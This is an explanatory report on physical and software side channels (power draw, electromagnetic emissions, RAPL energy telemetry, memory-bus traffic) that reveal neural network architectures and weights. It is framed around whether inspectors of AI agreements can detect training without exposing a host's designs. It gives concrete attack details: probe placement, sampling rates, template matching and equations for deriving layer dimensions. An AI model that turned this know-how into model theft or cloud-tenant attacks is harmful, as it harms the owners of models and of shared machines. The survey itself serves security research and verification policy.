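# Power and electromagnetic side channels that reveal neural network architectures

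## What is a side channel, and what can it expose about a neural network?

A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as power draw, timing or a magnetic field, that carries information about what a machine is computing. Cryptographers began exploiting side channels in the 1990s, recovering secret keys from smart cards by measuring the power the cards used. Since about 2018, researchers have applied the same methods to chips that run neural networks.

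Some proposals for AI agreements rely on inspectors being able to use power readings to check whether the chips in a data centre are training a large model. The same readings might also expose how the host, the party whose data centre it is, designs its models. Inspectors therefore need a measurement that can detect large-scale training without revealing the design. Whether such a measurement exists depends partly on what a network consists of and partly on where and how often the inspector measures.

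### The parts of a network

A neural network takes in numbers (the pixels of an image, say) and passes them through a sequence of layers. In a fully connected layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number called the bias, and puts the total through a simple nonlinear function. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, a survey of the early attacks, write the whole operation in one line:

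output = activation( Σ weight · input + bias )

The nonlinear part is the activation function. ReLU, one of the most common, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, while sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Other layer types arrange the arithmetic differently. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes the same kind of weighted sum at each position. A pooling layer shrinks the result, for example by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block. Attention layers, a central part of the transformer networks behind language models, compute how relevant the parts of an input are to one another.

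In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) describe a network's architecture as the number, order and types of its layers, plus each layer's settings, above all its dimensions. VGGNet and ResNet, two well-known image networks, use the same kinds of layer but differ in how many they stack and in what order. Each layer's dimensions also constrain the next layer's. If one layer outputs 512 numbers, the next has to accept 512, so an observer who works out one layer has learned something about its neighbour.

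Weights are harder to recover than the architecture because there are so many of them. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons can be described by its type, two dimensions and an activation function, but it has 500,000 weights. A large language model has billions or more.

A forward pass runs an input through the network from the first layer to the last. Inference, the everyday use of a finished model, consists of forward passes. In training, the machine runs a forward pass on a batch of examples and compares the output with the right answers. A backward pass then works from the last layer to the first to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and a weight update adjusts the weights accordingly. A training run repeats this cycle, called a training step, many times. Most published side-channel attacks target inference, so an inspector interested in training has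 to apply their results with some care.

*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), reviews the physical attacks and sorts them by what the attacker wants, which may be the inputs, the architecture or the parameters (weights and biases). Inputs such as medical scans or a user's prompts can themselves be sensitive. Every weight-stealing attack in the review either recovered the architecture first or assumed that the attacker already had it. Weights have been harder to recover than architecture. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, by Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), notes that earlier work had recovered layer types, activation functions and whole high-level designs, but only small numbers of weights.

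### Why computation leaks

A chip computes by switching transistors. When a transistor switches, charge moves on to or off its gate, and that movement consumes power and produces electromagnetic radiation. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) explain in *Introduction to differential power analysis* that the amounts depend on the operation and the data. An addition and a load from memory may use different circuits, and adding the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 may switch more transistors than adding 01 and 00.

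The data a chip processes has only a small effect on its power consumption. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 power traces (a trace is a series of readings over time) from a smart card as it encrypted different messages, and examined the moment when it computed a particular bit. The readings averaged 116.9 units when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, with a spread of about ten units in each group. A single reading is too noisy to determine the bit, but a few thousand are enough. Correlation power analysis, the usual method for extracting a neural network's weights, relies on differences of this kind.

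The effect of the operation is often large enough to see in a trace. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) shows a trace from a smart card running DES, a cipher that scrambles data in sixteen rounds, and all sixteen are plainly visible. Seeing the rounds gave nothing away by itself, because cipher designs are public and only the key is secret. The design of a commercial neural network is itself a secret, so even counting the humps in a trace reveals something the owner wanted to hide.

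On a GPU, the parallel processor that runs most large networks, the humps come from how the chip schedules its work. Maia and colleagues explain that a GPU's many cores carry out one operation together and must all finish before the next begins. Power draw falls sharply during the short wait between operations, marking the boundary between them. They also found that the signal depended on the kind of operation and hardly at all on the particular numbers in it, which makes it more useful for recovering a network's architecture than its weights.

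The duration and intensity of each operation depend on the dimensions of the layer. Horváth and colleagues calculate that in a convolution with a stride of one (the kernel moves one pixel at a time), a 3×3 kernel fits on a 224×224 image in 222×222 positions and needs nine multiplications at each, or 443,556 in all. A 5×5 kernel needs 1,210,000, nearly three times as many, and takes correspondingly longer on a simple processor. On a GPU the relation is less direct. As Maia and colleagues increased the batch size (the number of inputs processed together), the GPU first used more of its cores and drew more power. Once every core was busy, larger batches made the operation last longer without raising the power.

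An attacker can measure changes in a circuit's current without touching the circuit. The current in a wire creates a magnetic field that rises and falls with it, and a small coil nearby converts changes in the field into a voltage that a computer can record.

### How often to take a reading

The sampling rate is the number of readings per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Kocher, Jaffe and Jun give the example of a one-millisecond operation, which produces a trace of 5,000 points at five million readings per second. At 100 readings per second, readings are ten milliseconds apart, so the entire operation can fall between two of them.

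A meter that takes snapshots may miss the operation completely, while one that averages will combine its energy with that of everything else that happened in the same ten milliseconds. Either way, the trace loses the operation's length and shape, and later processing cannot recover them. An observer needs more than two readings per cycle to follow a repeating pattern. With fewer, the pattern disappears into the average or shows up as a false, slower rhythm.

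Suppose a network's forward pass runs through 100 layers of equal duration in 50 milliseconds, or half a millisecond per layer. At 10,000 Hz, an observer gets five readings per layer, which may be enough to tell a long layer from a short one. At 1,000 Hz, the observer gets one reading for every two layers. At 10 Hz, the observer gets one reading for every two complete passes and can't distinguish individual layers, although a change from busy to idle would still be obvious.

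The sampling rate an attacker needs depends on the target. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) sought individual weights and took 20 billion readings per second from a GPU running at 920 million clock cycles per second, or about 22 readings per cycle. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) sought only the architecture, and eight million readings per second were enough. Their signal was a radio emission at around five gigahertz, which is too fast to sample directly at eight million readings per second. But a radio receiver can remove the fast carrier wave and keep only the slower changes in its strength, much as an AM radio does, and those changes carry the information about the network's activity.

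### Where an observer can stand

The closest position for a probe is directly over the chip, in the near field. Horvath and colleagues estimate where the near field ends with a standard formula, R = 2D²/λ, where D is the largest dimension of the radiating source and λ is the wavelength. For a GPU die 2.5 centimetres across and a wavelength of about 12 centimetres, R is roughly one centimetre. They warn that this figure is rough because the die may not be the part that radiates. Near-field work requires patience and physical access to an opened machine. Their target was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU module whose bare silicon is exposed, and they used infrared images of the die to decide where to put the probe. On a large graphics card, the attacker would have to remove the heatsink, and the card might then overheat and shut down during the attack.

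Maia and colleagues placed a three-dollar induction sensor within a few millimetres of the cable that powers the GPU. The attacker has to reach the cable, which normally means getting inside the computer's case, but does not have to touch the GPU or run any software on the machine. The older method, a small resistor in series with the power supply, gives a cleaner reading of the current but requires breaking into the circuit.

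Further away, in the far field, an attacker can pick up emissions with an antenna. Horvath and colleagues did this with a consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090, at 25 centimetres, and at 100 centimetres with a pane of glass in between. Xiao and colleagues tested five consumer GPUs at distances of up to six metres and through walls. They envisage an attacker who needs only access to the building and walks along a corridor with the receiver in a backpack. Measurements from further away are noisier because the magnetic fields that give the cleanest signal fade within a short distance, and the radio waves that travel further are weaker and subject to interference from other transmitters nearby.

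An observer with access to the circuit board can also tap the memory bus, the wires that carry data between the processor and its memory. This records the traffic itself, whereas a power sensor measures only the power used to produce it. Tapping the bus requires the most intrusive access after the near-field probe, because someone has to attach equipment to a working machine.

An attacker needs no equipment to collect telemetry, because modern chips have built-in sensors for power, temperature and memory use, and software such as NVIDIA's NVML reads them out. Méndez Real and Salvador distinguish these deliberately published readings from unintended leaks, but note that an attacker can exploit both in the same way. The attacker needs an account on the machine with permission to read the sensors, though the chip's maker decides how often the readings refresh. Sharing a machine also allows other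 attacks. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes attackers who rent time on the same cloud GPU as their victim and time the delays as the chip switches between the two customers' jobs.

The last option is a meter on a rack (a cabinet of servers) or on the supply to a whole building. It requires no access to the computers, only the cooperation of whoever runs the electrical system, so a host would probably agree to it most readily. However, the meter measures the combined draw of many chips, fans and power supplies, and the electronics between the chips and the meter smooth out fast changes. The attacks that Horváth and colleagues catalogue all assume that the attacker is close to the device, so they offer no direct evidence about what such a meter reveals.

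### What published attackers already know

Horváth and colleagues list three capabilities that all these attacks assume: the attacker is near a device that has no countermeasures, can collect and analyse its power and electromagnetic traces, and owns an identical device. The attacker runs known networks on the identical device, records the traces, and learns which pattern belongs to which layer. The attacker then matches the victim's trace against those patterns.

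The other assumptions vary with the attacker's goal. Attackers who want the weights need to know the inputs and the architecture, and in two cases also the hardware design. Attackers who want the inputs need to know the input dimensions or the architecture, and some also need the weights. Attackers who want the architecture need the least. Of the twelve works in the catalogue that targeted only the architecture, seven assume known inputs, and at least one of those seven, by Maia and colleagues, requires only the size of the input, not its values.

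Attackers also implicitly assume that the victim's design is ordinary. They typically consider only four activation functions, square kernels and a stride of one or two, and some only choose from a list of well-known networks. Horváth and colleagues tested this assumption by running a convolution with a 1×4 kernel and another with a 2×2 kernel on the same chip. The traces looked nearly identical apart from a slight difference in timing, so an attacker who had ruled out non-square kernels would have reported the wrong architecture.

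The catalogue is also narrow, with no attacks on transformers among its 27 entries. Thirteen entries concern FPGAs (chips that a user can rewire for a given task), eight concern ordinary processors and only six concern GPUs.

Some of these assumptions have weakened since 2024. The method of Xiao and colleagues needs no prior knowledge of the network, its input size or its batch size, and knowing the GPU model helps but is not required. An inspector can easily get a practice device if the host uses GPUs that anyone can buy, but is much less likely to know the inputs, since nobody expects a host to disclose its training data. The assumption that the network has an ordinary design may fail where the host has the most to lose. Horváth and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot build a library of patterns for a type of layer that its inventor has never made public.

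## How do power draw and magnetic fields reveal a network's layers?

A simple processor computes a network one neuron after another, so the parts of the network appear in order in the processor's electromagnetic trace. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) used this to recover whole networks from an 8-bit Atmel ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. Both are microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors found in wearables and security cameras. They opened the chip packages, held a probe over the silicon, and recorded the emissions with an oscilloscope while feeding the networks random inputs. They argue that better antennas would make opening the package unnecessary, but they did not test this.

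Each neuron leaves a run of peaks in the trace, one per multiplication, followed by a differently shaped stretch for the activation function. *SCA Strikes Back* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2022), a later summary of the work, shows a close-up of one neuron with twenty multiplication peaks and then a ReLU, so the neuron had twenty inputs. It also compares three small networks, one with a hidden layer of 6 neurons, one with layers of 6 and 5, and one with layers of 6, 5 and 5. An observer can count 6, 11 and 16 neurons in the traces but can't see where one layer ends and the next begins.

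The attacker can find the boundaries between layers because neurons in the first layer work directly on the inputs the attacker supplied. Their emissions correlate with those inputs more strongly than later neurons' emissions do, so the first layer ends where the correlation falls. The attacker then calculates the first layer's outputs, treats them as the inputs to the second layer, and repeats the test. Calculating the outputs requires the layer's weights, so this attack has to extract weights and architecture together.

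Activation functions take different amounts of time to run. ReLU only compares a number with zero. Sigmoid, tanh and softmax (which turns a layer's outputs into probabilities) need exponentials and divisions, and the code for those takes different paths for different numbers, so the running time varies with the input. Batina and colleagues timed all four functions on 2,000 random inputs each, and the timing patterns were distinct enough to identify each function. Max pooling and average pooling are also easy to tell apart, because max pooling compares numbers while average pooling adds and divides them.

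They tested the complete attack on the Cortex-M3 with two networks. The first had fully connected layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons and sorted measurements from a public side-channel contest into nine classes. The original network's accuracy was 60.90%, and the recovered copy's was 60.87%. The second was a small image classifier with three convolutional layers, three pooling layers and one fully connected layer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the original's accuracy was 78.47% and the copy's was 78.11%.

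These copies ran on recovered weights, so the close match means the attack got almost everything that mattered in the two networks. But according to *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), the 2019 attack did not identify the kernel size, stride and padding of convolutions (padding is the border of extra values around an image), or the size and stride of pooling layers. An attacker would have needed to know those settings already to rebuild the image classifier.

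The attack also relied on the processor working through neurons in sequence. A GPU computes thousands of them at once, which merges their peaks.

### A three-dollar sensor on a GPU's power cable

On a GPU, the short drops in power between operations remain visible, and Maia and colleagues built their attack on them. They call each operation a step. A layer usually has several steps, such as a convolution, the activation function after it, and batch normalisation, which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard range.

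Maia and colleagues use a Texas Instruments DRV425 sensor, which takes 47,000 readings per second. Earlier electromagnetic attacks used probes that cost over $1,500, and earlier power attacks took between 400,000 and 2.5 billion readings per second. Maia and colleagues warn against sampling much below 47,000 readings per second, because short events such as activation functions and small matrix multiplications would be hard to capture.

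The attacker first needs traces of known networks, with each reading labelled by the step that produced it. Standard machine-learning software can log when each operation starts and stops, but the GPU and the sensor run on different clocks. Maia and colleagues therefore made the GPU do a short burst of heavy arithmetic just before each network ran, which left a spike in the trace that they could line up with the log. They recorded 500 networks this way, some random and some variants of VGG and ResNet, with 70,933 steps in all.

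They then trained a recurrent neural network to label each reading as convolution, ReLU, max pooling and so on. This type of network processes a sequence in order and carries information forward from earlier elements. Theirs was bidirectional, meaning it ran through the sequence both forwards and backwards, so each label could depend on the readings before and after. This helps because the order of steps is fairly predictable (pooling, for instance, tends to follow convolutions). The classifier took 128 readings at a time, or about 2.7 milliseconds of signal. An unbroken run of one label counts as one step.

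Simple rules then clean up the result by merging neighbouring steps of the same type, removing pooling that comes before an activation function, and removing any activation step larger than the convolution before it. These rules are based on how ordinary networks are built, so they could delete a real but unusual step.

**Estimating dimensions.** Each segment of the trace now has a type but no dimensions. To estimate them, Maia and colleagues trained a separate small network for each setting of each layer type, such as the kernel size of a convolution. Each network takes a summary of two segments, the layer's main operation and the step immediately after it. The summary contains each segment's duration and its average signal in equal windows. The following step is useful because an activation function processes every number the layer outputs, so its duration indicates the output's size.

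**Making the layers fit.** Errors in these estimates would produce a network that cannot run, for example one in which a layer outputs 221 numbers per row and the next expects 226. The last stage looks for whole numbers that stay as close as possible to the estimates while obeying the rules that any working network must obey. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

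minimise Σ (x − x*)²

Here x* is the estimate of a setting, x is the value finally chosen, and the sum runs over all the settings of all the layers. Each layer's output must equal the next layer's input, and the first layer's input must equal the known input size. A convolution's output cannot exceed its input, and its kernel size must be odd, which is a rule of thumb and not a necessity. Convolutions must also satisfy the standard formula for their output size, where the outer brackets mean rounding down:

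output = ⌊(input + 2·padding − dilation·(kernel − 1) − 1) / stride⌋ + 1

Dilation is the spacing between the kernel's elements and is almost always 1. Suppose the input is 224 pixels wide, and the estimates are a kernel of 3, a padding of 1, a stride of 1, an output of 221 and a next-layer input of 226. Keeping the kernel, padding and stride makes the output and the next-layer input both 224, and the squared corrections add up to 3² + 2² = 13. Changing the padding to 0 makes both 222, and the sum is 1² + 4² + 1² = 18. The program therefore picks 224.

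The formula divides by the stride, which would make the problem hard to solve if the stride were unknown. Maia and colleagues therefore fixed stride and dilation at their estimated values, since both have few plausible values and the estimates were reliable. Ordinary commercial software then easily solved problems with more than 1,000 unknowns.

### How close the reconstructions came

Maia and colleagues scored each reconstruction by its edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the reconstructed sequence of steps into the true one. Dividing this by the number of steps in the true network gives the normalised edit distance. For example, if the true sequence is convolution, ReLU, pooling, convolution, ReLU, and the attacker reports convolution, ReLU, convolution, sigmoid, the correction takes one insertion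 and one replacement. The distance is therefore 2, and the normalised distance is 2/5, or 0.4. The measure covers only the type and order of steps, so a reconstruction with every dimension wrong could still score a perfect 0.

On an NVIDIA Titan V, the method reconstructed 40 of 64 test networks exactly. The mean normalised distance across all 64 was 0.118. Since exact matches have a distance of zero, the other 24 must average about 0.31, or roughly three errors for every ten steps.

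How much such errors matter depends on what the attacker wants. Maia and colleagues made random changes to AlexNet, an eight-layer image network from 2012, and trained each altered version on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell as the normalised distance rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

The classifier labelled 96.8% of individual readings correctly, but about three quarters of those readings came from convolutions, which take the longest and are the easiest to recognise. Results varied much more for other steps. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of reported instances that were correct with the share of true instances that the classifier found. The best possible score is 1.

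| Step | F1 score on the Titan V |
|---|---|
| Convolution | 0.99 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.95 |
| ReLU | 0.91 |
| Fully connected | 0.85 |
| Max pooling | 0.81 |
| Tanh | 0.65 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.65 |
| ELU | 0.59 |
| Sigmoid | 0.59 |
| Average pooling | 0.50 |

Scores are low for steps that are both short and uncommon in the training data. Dividing the number of readings by the number of layers gives roughly 250 per convolution but only about 30 per activation function. An attacker could therefore trust an identified convolution far more than an identified sigmoid.

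The published accuracy scores for layer dimensions cover only convolutional layers. Across 1,804 of these layers, the estimators got the kernel size, stride, padding, input size and output size right 96 to 97% of the time. Maia and colleagues did not report accuracy for the number of kernels in a layer, which largely determines how many weights the layer has.

They also trained the reconstructed networks from scratch and compared their accuracy with the originals', using seven well-known networks on CIFAR-10 and traces from four types of GPU. The copies of six networks came within about 1.6 percentage points of the original on every GPU. The deepest network, ResNet-101, scored 91.58%, and its copy reconstructed from Titan V traces scored 91.91%. The exception was AlexNet, whose copies scored about 85% against the original's 81.68%. This gap appeared on all four GPUs, so the copies probably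 differed from the original in some consistent way that happened to improve accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the copy of ResNet-18 scored 64.6% against the original's 64.1%, and the copy of ResNet-50 scored 61.8% against 62.6%.

Matching accuracy is limited evidence of a correct reconstruction, since many different designs reach about 90% on CIFAR-10. A stricter test is whether the copy makes the same mistakes as the original. Maia and colleagues slightly altered images to fool the retrained copy, then tried them on the original. For the three ResNets, 84 to 99% of these images fooled the original too, about the same share as when they built the copy from the true architecture. This suggests that the reconstructions were close to the real designs.

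### What the GPU attack depends on

The attacker has to know the input size and send a batch large enough to keep the GPU busy. For ImageNet networks, Maia and colleagues suggest 64 to 96 images. With a single image, each operation may finish before the power draw settles at a steady level, which makes the boundaries between operations hard to find. An attacker who can only observe the machine can't choose the batch size, but many operators use large batches anyway because they use the hardware more efficiently.

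The attacker also needs the same type of GPU as the victim, running the same software versions. A card of the same model in another computer works almost as well as the victim's own. After training on readings from one GTX 1080, the classifier correctly labelled 94.5% of readings from another GTX 1080 in a machine with a different processor and memory.

Accuracy falls when the victim's GPU is missing from the training data. Maia and colleagues trained on five cards and tested on a sixth:

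| Victim's card | Card missing from training | Card included in training |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 960 | 61.3% | 96.5% |
| GTX 1060 | 77.4% | 88.6% |
| GTX 1070 | 83.4% | 93.4% |
| GTX 1080 (three versions) | 87.1 to 93.9% | 91.7 to 95.8% |

The classifier did well on each of the three GTX 1080 cards even when that card was held out, because the training data still included the other two. It did worst on the GTX 960, the oldest of the group. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's card could train one classifier on many cards and accept a small loss in accuracy, provided the right card is among them.

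Maia and colleagues' method assumes that a network is mostly a single chain of layers. It can detect that the GPU added two sets of numbers, but not where those numbers came from, so it cannot recover designs with complicated branches. It also covers only inference. They suggest, but did not test, that it might extend to training if the attacker could isolate the forward passes, and that the many repeated passes of a training run might improve accuracy.

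### Matching one layer at a time

A classifier trained in advance can recognise only the layer types and settings in its training examples. Kurian and colleagues avoided this limit by generating the examples during the attack. They attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator that runs trained networks in cameras and similar devices. Google has not published the chip's internal design.

Kurian and colleagues began by counting the plausible settings for one layer. They listed 432 for convolution, 48 for depthwise convolution (which filters each channel of an image separately), 48 for pooling and 5,000 for fully connected layers, a total of 5,528. The same layer can produce different traces in different networks, so a library with one trace per setting would be manageable but incomplete. They showed this by running two networks that ended in identical pooling layers, one after a convolution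 with 8 kernels and the other after one with 32. The pooling layers produced very different traces because the second processed four times as many channels.

A library would therefore need an entry for every combination of layers. Two layers have about 30 million combinations (5,528²) and three have about 170 billion.

The attack recovers the network one layer at a time, from front to back. The attacker records one trace of the victim, then loads a one-layer network with each of the 5,528 settings onto the device and records a trace of each. The attacker slides each of these traces along the start of the victim's trace and calculates the correlation at every position. The best match identifies the first layer's settings and the point where it begins. The attacker then fixes that layer, builds 5,528 two-layer networks that all start with it, and repeats the search for the second layer. The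 network is complete when hardly any of the victim's trace remains. The number of recordings grows linearly with the number of layers instead of exponentially.

Kurian and colleagues removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral development board and used a motorised table to scan the chip with a probe. They found the chip's operating frequency, 500 MHz, and the spot with the strongest signal. Their oscilloscope took 1.25 billion readings per second, or 6,000 to 10,000 per layer, and one trace per template was enough.

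The tests covered 18 networks for tasks such as image classification, object detection and pose estimation, with 28 to 242 layers. The mean accuracy was 99.91%, and the attack recovered 14 of the 18 networks without error. The mistakes were small. In MobileNet V2, the attack estimated 963 neurons in a fully connected layer instead of 965, and got the network's other 307 settings right.

That score does not cover how the layers connect. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers take input from more than one earlier layer, and the trace does not show which ones. Kurian and colleagues found that setting a candidate layer's weights to zero weakened the signal when the chip later added that layer's output to another. An attacker could use this to trace the connection, but only by tampering with the victim's network, which they left outside the study's scope. The method fails when the chip joins two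 outputs end to end, because that takes the same work whatever the values are. For the 18 test networks, they assumed that the attacker had guessed the connections correctly, though a wrong guess did not prevent the recovery of later layers.

The attack takes about three hours per layer, so the 28-layer MobileNet V1 would take three and a half days and the 242-layer network about a month. The attacker also has to be able to load other networks onto the device. Visiting inspectors would rarely be allowed to do this on a host's machines. They might be able to build the templates on identical hardware elsewhere, but Kurian and colleagues did not test that.

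The method works without a list of known networks, but it needs a list of possible layer types, so an unpublished type could still make it fail.

### Reading power through software

The attacks described so far require a sensor beside the chip or its power cable. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) requires only an account on the same computer as the victim. Intel and AMD processors include a feature called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), which estimates the energy used by the processor cores and memory and makes the estimates available to software. Gao and colleagues read these estimates 1,000 times per second while the victim's network ran on the processor, without a GPU. Cloud providers offer ordinary processors for inference because they can be cheaper than GPUs.

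At 1,000 readings per second, the drops between operations no longer show up clearly. Gao and colleagues trained the recurrent classifier of Maia and colleagues on their own traces of 500 networks, and the sequences it reconstructed were only 54% accurate, where accuracy is one minus the normalised edit distance. Gao and colleagues' own classifier, trained on the same networks, reached 96%.

They made two main changes. They combined the recurrent network with a U-Net, a design that computer scientists developed for outlining regions in biomedical images, so that the classifier could learn the shape of a stretch of signal as well as its order. They also changed how the classifier learned from its errors. In one of their traces, a single convolution took up more than half of the readings, while a fully connected layer had as few as one or two. A classifier that counts every reading equally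 can do well while ignoring the short layers. So they added a second penalty that counts every layer equally:

penalty = −log(P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)

P₁ is the average probability the classifier gave the correct label across the first layer's readings, P₂ is the same for the second layer, and so on. If the classifier misses even a tiny layer, one of the factors falls close to zero and the penalty becomes large. Without this term, accuracy fell from 96% to 84%.

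Gao and colleagues also recovered the number of kernels in each convolution, which can take too many values for a classifier to learn one by one. They noticed that the trace of a convolution was roughly proportional to the amount of arithmetic in it:

operations = (input channels × kernel²) × (kernels × output height × output width) × batch size

Once the attacker has estimated a layer's total multiplications and knows its other dimensions, division gives the number of kernels. For example, a layer with 64 input channels, a 3×3 kernel and a 56×56 output needs about 1.8 million multiplications per image for each kernel. If the attacker estimates 220 million multiplications per image from the trace, the result is about 122 kernels. The method then rounds to the nearest power of two, 128. This assumes the victim followed the convention of using powers of two, so the method would report 128 even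 if the layer had 96 kernels.

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures and tested on 1,152 others, ranging from 2 to 152 layers. Using one trace of each test network, the method reached 99.75% accuracy for the sequence of layers and an average F1 score of 99.60% for the layers' settings. For the number of kernels it was 98.9%. But the same generator produced the training and test networks, which were VGG and ResNet variants and random arrangements of the same few layer types. The scores therefore show how well the method handles new arrangements of layer types it was trained on.

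A rate of 1,000 readings per second did better than the 47,000 of Maia and colleagues, probably mainly because the processor was slow. It was a workstation chip working through batches of 64 to 256 images, and the average layer took about a second.

| Attack | Chip | Readings per second | Approximate time per layer | Approximate readings per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Titan V GPU | 47,000 | 5 milliseconds (convolutions) | 250 |
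| Kurian and colleagues | Edge TPU | 1.25 billion | 5 to 8 microseconds | 6,000 to 10,000 |
| Gao and colleagues | Xeon processor | 1,000 | 1 second | 1,000 |

At 1,000 readings per second, the Titan V would have given about five readings per convolution and often none for an activation function. Identifying a layer depends on how many readings it spans, so a fixed limit on an inspector's sampling rate would protect a fast chip much better than a slow one. The limit would protect less if the host ran very large layers or batches, because those take longer even on a fast chip.

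The software attack also depended on a matching processor. When Gao and colleagues tried their classifier on a different Intel chip, accuracy fell from 99.75% to 59.83%. Further training on recordings of 100 architectures from the new chip raised it to 97.55%, so an attacker with the right hardware can adapt an existing classifier instead of training a new one. Other activity on the machine reduced accuracy less. With an ordinary web server running alongside, accuracy on 100 random networks dropped from 98.1% to 94.8%, and combining three traces of each network raised it to 96.9%.

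The attack also requires access to the readings. Linux had already restricted RAPL to administrators after an earlier attack on cryptographic software. Gao and colleagues found that it was still open to programs inside Docker containers, which cloud companies use to separate customers who share a machine. They reported this to Docker in July 2023, and Docker prepared a fix. They also found that some types of Amazon cloud server exposed the readings. They did not attempt a reconstruction there, but showed that one network's memory-energy trace had a similar shape on an Amazon server and on their own machine.

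## What does traffic between chip and memory reveal?

Gao and colleagues had to use a layer's energy consumption to estimate how much arithmetic it did. An observer who can see data moving between a chip and its memory can count the bytes, which gives the layer's dimensions much more directly.

A large network does not fit on the chip that runs it, so the chip keeps the weights and intermediate results in separate memory and transfers them over a bus. To run a layer, it reads the layer's input and weights and writes the output, which it reads back as input to the next layer. Each transfer has an address, a direction (read or write), a size and a time. The weights don't change during inference, so the chip only reads them. Layer outputs are the main data it writes and later reads, a pattern called read-after-write. When the chip starts reading from a block it has just finished writing, a new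 layer has begun.

Encryption hides the contents of these transfers, but ordinary memory needs an address to fetch data, so the address often travels unencrypted. The volume and timing of the transfers also remain visible. For example, a layer with 73,728 bytes of weights still loads 73,728 bytes when the weights are encrypted.

### Deriving a layer from three volumes

Suppose an observer sees a convolution read 200,704 bytes of input and 73,728 bytes of weights, then write 401,408 bytes of output. Each value takes one byte, and the layer has no biases. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, set out the equations that connect these volumes to the layer's design, assuming square images and kernels:

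input = input width² × input channels

output = output width² × output channels

weights = kernel width² × input channels × output channels

From the previous layer, the observer already knows that the input is 56×56 with 64 channels, which makes 200,704 values. The output could be 56×56 with 128 channels, since that makes 401,408 values. Dividing the weights by 64 × 128 then gives a kernel area of 9, so the kernel is 3×3. An output of 28×28 with 512 channels also makes 401,408 values, but the kernel area would be 73,728 / (64 × 512) = 2.25, and no kernel is one and a half pixels wide. The other ways to split the output volume fail too:

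| Output shape | Implied kernel area | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 112×112×32 | 36 | Impossible, because the output is wider than the input |
| 64×64×98 | 11.8 | Impossible, not a whole number squared |
| 56×56×128 | 9 | A 3×3 kernel |
| 32×32×392 | 2.9 | Impossible, not a whole number squared |
| 28×28×512 | 2.25 | Impossible, not a whole number squared |
| 14×14×2,048 | 0.56 | Impossible, smaller than one pixel |

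Maia and colleagues used similar consistency rules to correct noisy estimates, but here the observer starts from exact counts and can use the rules to eliminate a wrong candidate outright.

The result depends on knowing the input's shape. An input of 112×112 with 16 channels also takes up 200,704 bytes. A 6×6 kernel that moves two pixels at a time would turn it into a 56×56×128 output using 73,728 weights, which matches all three volumes. The observer therefore has to start from the known shape of the network's input and work forward layer by layer, and a mistake in one layer carries over to the next.

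Some layers remain ambiguous even then. Suppose the chip writes only 100,352 bytes, which is a 28×28 output with 128 channels. The layer could be a 3×3 convolution with a stride of two, or one with a stride of one followed by 2×2 pooling, if the chip pools the result before writing it. Both versions move the same amount of data, but the second needs four times as many multiplications, so running time can help distinguish them.

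### From memory traces to candidate networks

Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) turned this reasoning into an attack in *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks through Side-Channel Information Leakage*. Mohammadi and colleagues describe its steps. The attacker finds layer boundaries from read-after-write patterns and separates inputs, weights and outputs by how the chip accesses them. The range of addresses in each block gives the block's size. The attacker then solves equations for kernel size, stride and padding, and discards candidates whose number of multiplications does not fit the layer's running time. The attack works even when the data is encrypted.

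The attack needs a complete trace of memory addresses, which Hua and colleagues got from inside the chip. According to Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay in *AI Attacks AI*, Hua's team designed the accelerator themselves, and a hardware Trojan (a hidden circuit added to a chip) gave access to the memory trace. The experiment therefore shows how much information a full trace contains, but an outsider would still need a way to get one from a commercial chip.

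For AlexNet, the attack left 24 possible structures. Liu and colleagues ran their own version on simulated traces of four networks with four to eight layers, which left between one and eight possible structures for each. The attacker can train every remaining candidate and keep the most accurate. This takes little compute for small image networks, but each trial takes more as the model grows.

Hua and colleagues then tried to recover the weights by exploiting zero pruning, the practice of not storing outputs that are zero. Many accelerators do this to reduce memory traffic. An attacker can therefore count the writes to learn how many outputs were above zero, even if the data is encrypted.

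To recover a weight w and bias b, the attacker sets every input to zero except one, x, so a single output before the activation function is w·x + b. The chip writes the result to memory only if it exceeds a threshold, and the attacker raises x until an extra write appears. If the threshold is 0 and the write appears at x = 2, then 2w + b = 0, which gives only the ratio of weight to bias. If the attacker can raise the threshold to 3 and the write now appears at x = 5, then 5w + b = 3. Together, the equations give w = 1 and b = −2. Gupta and colleagues list the need to control the threshold as a limitation of the attack. The attacker also has to choose the inputs, which a passive observer cannot do.

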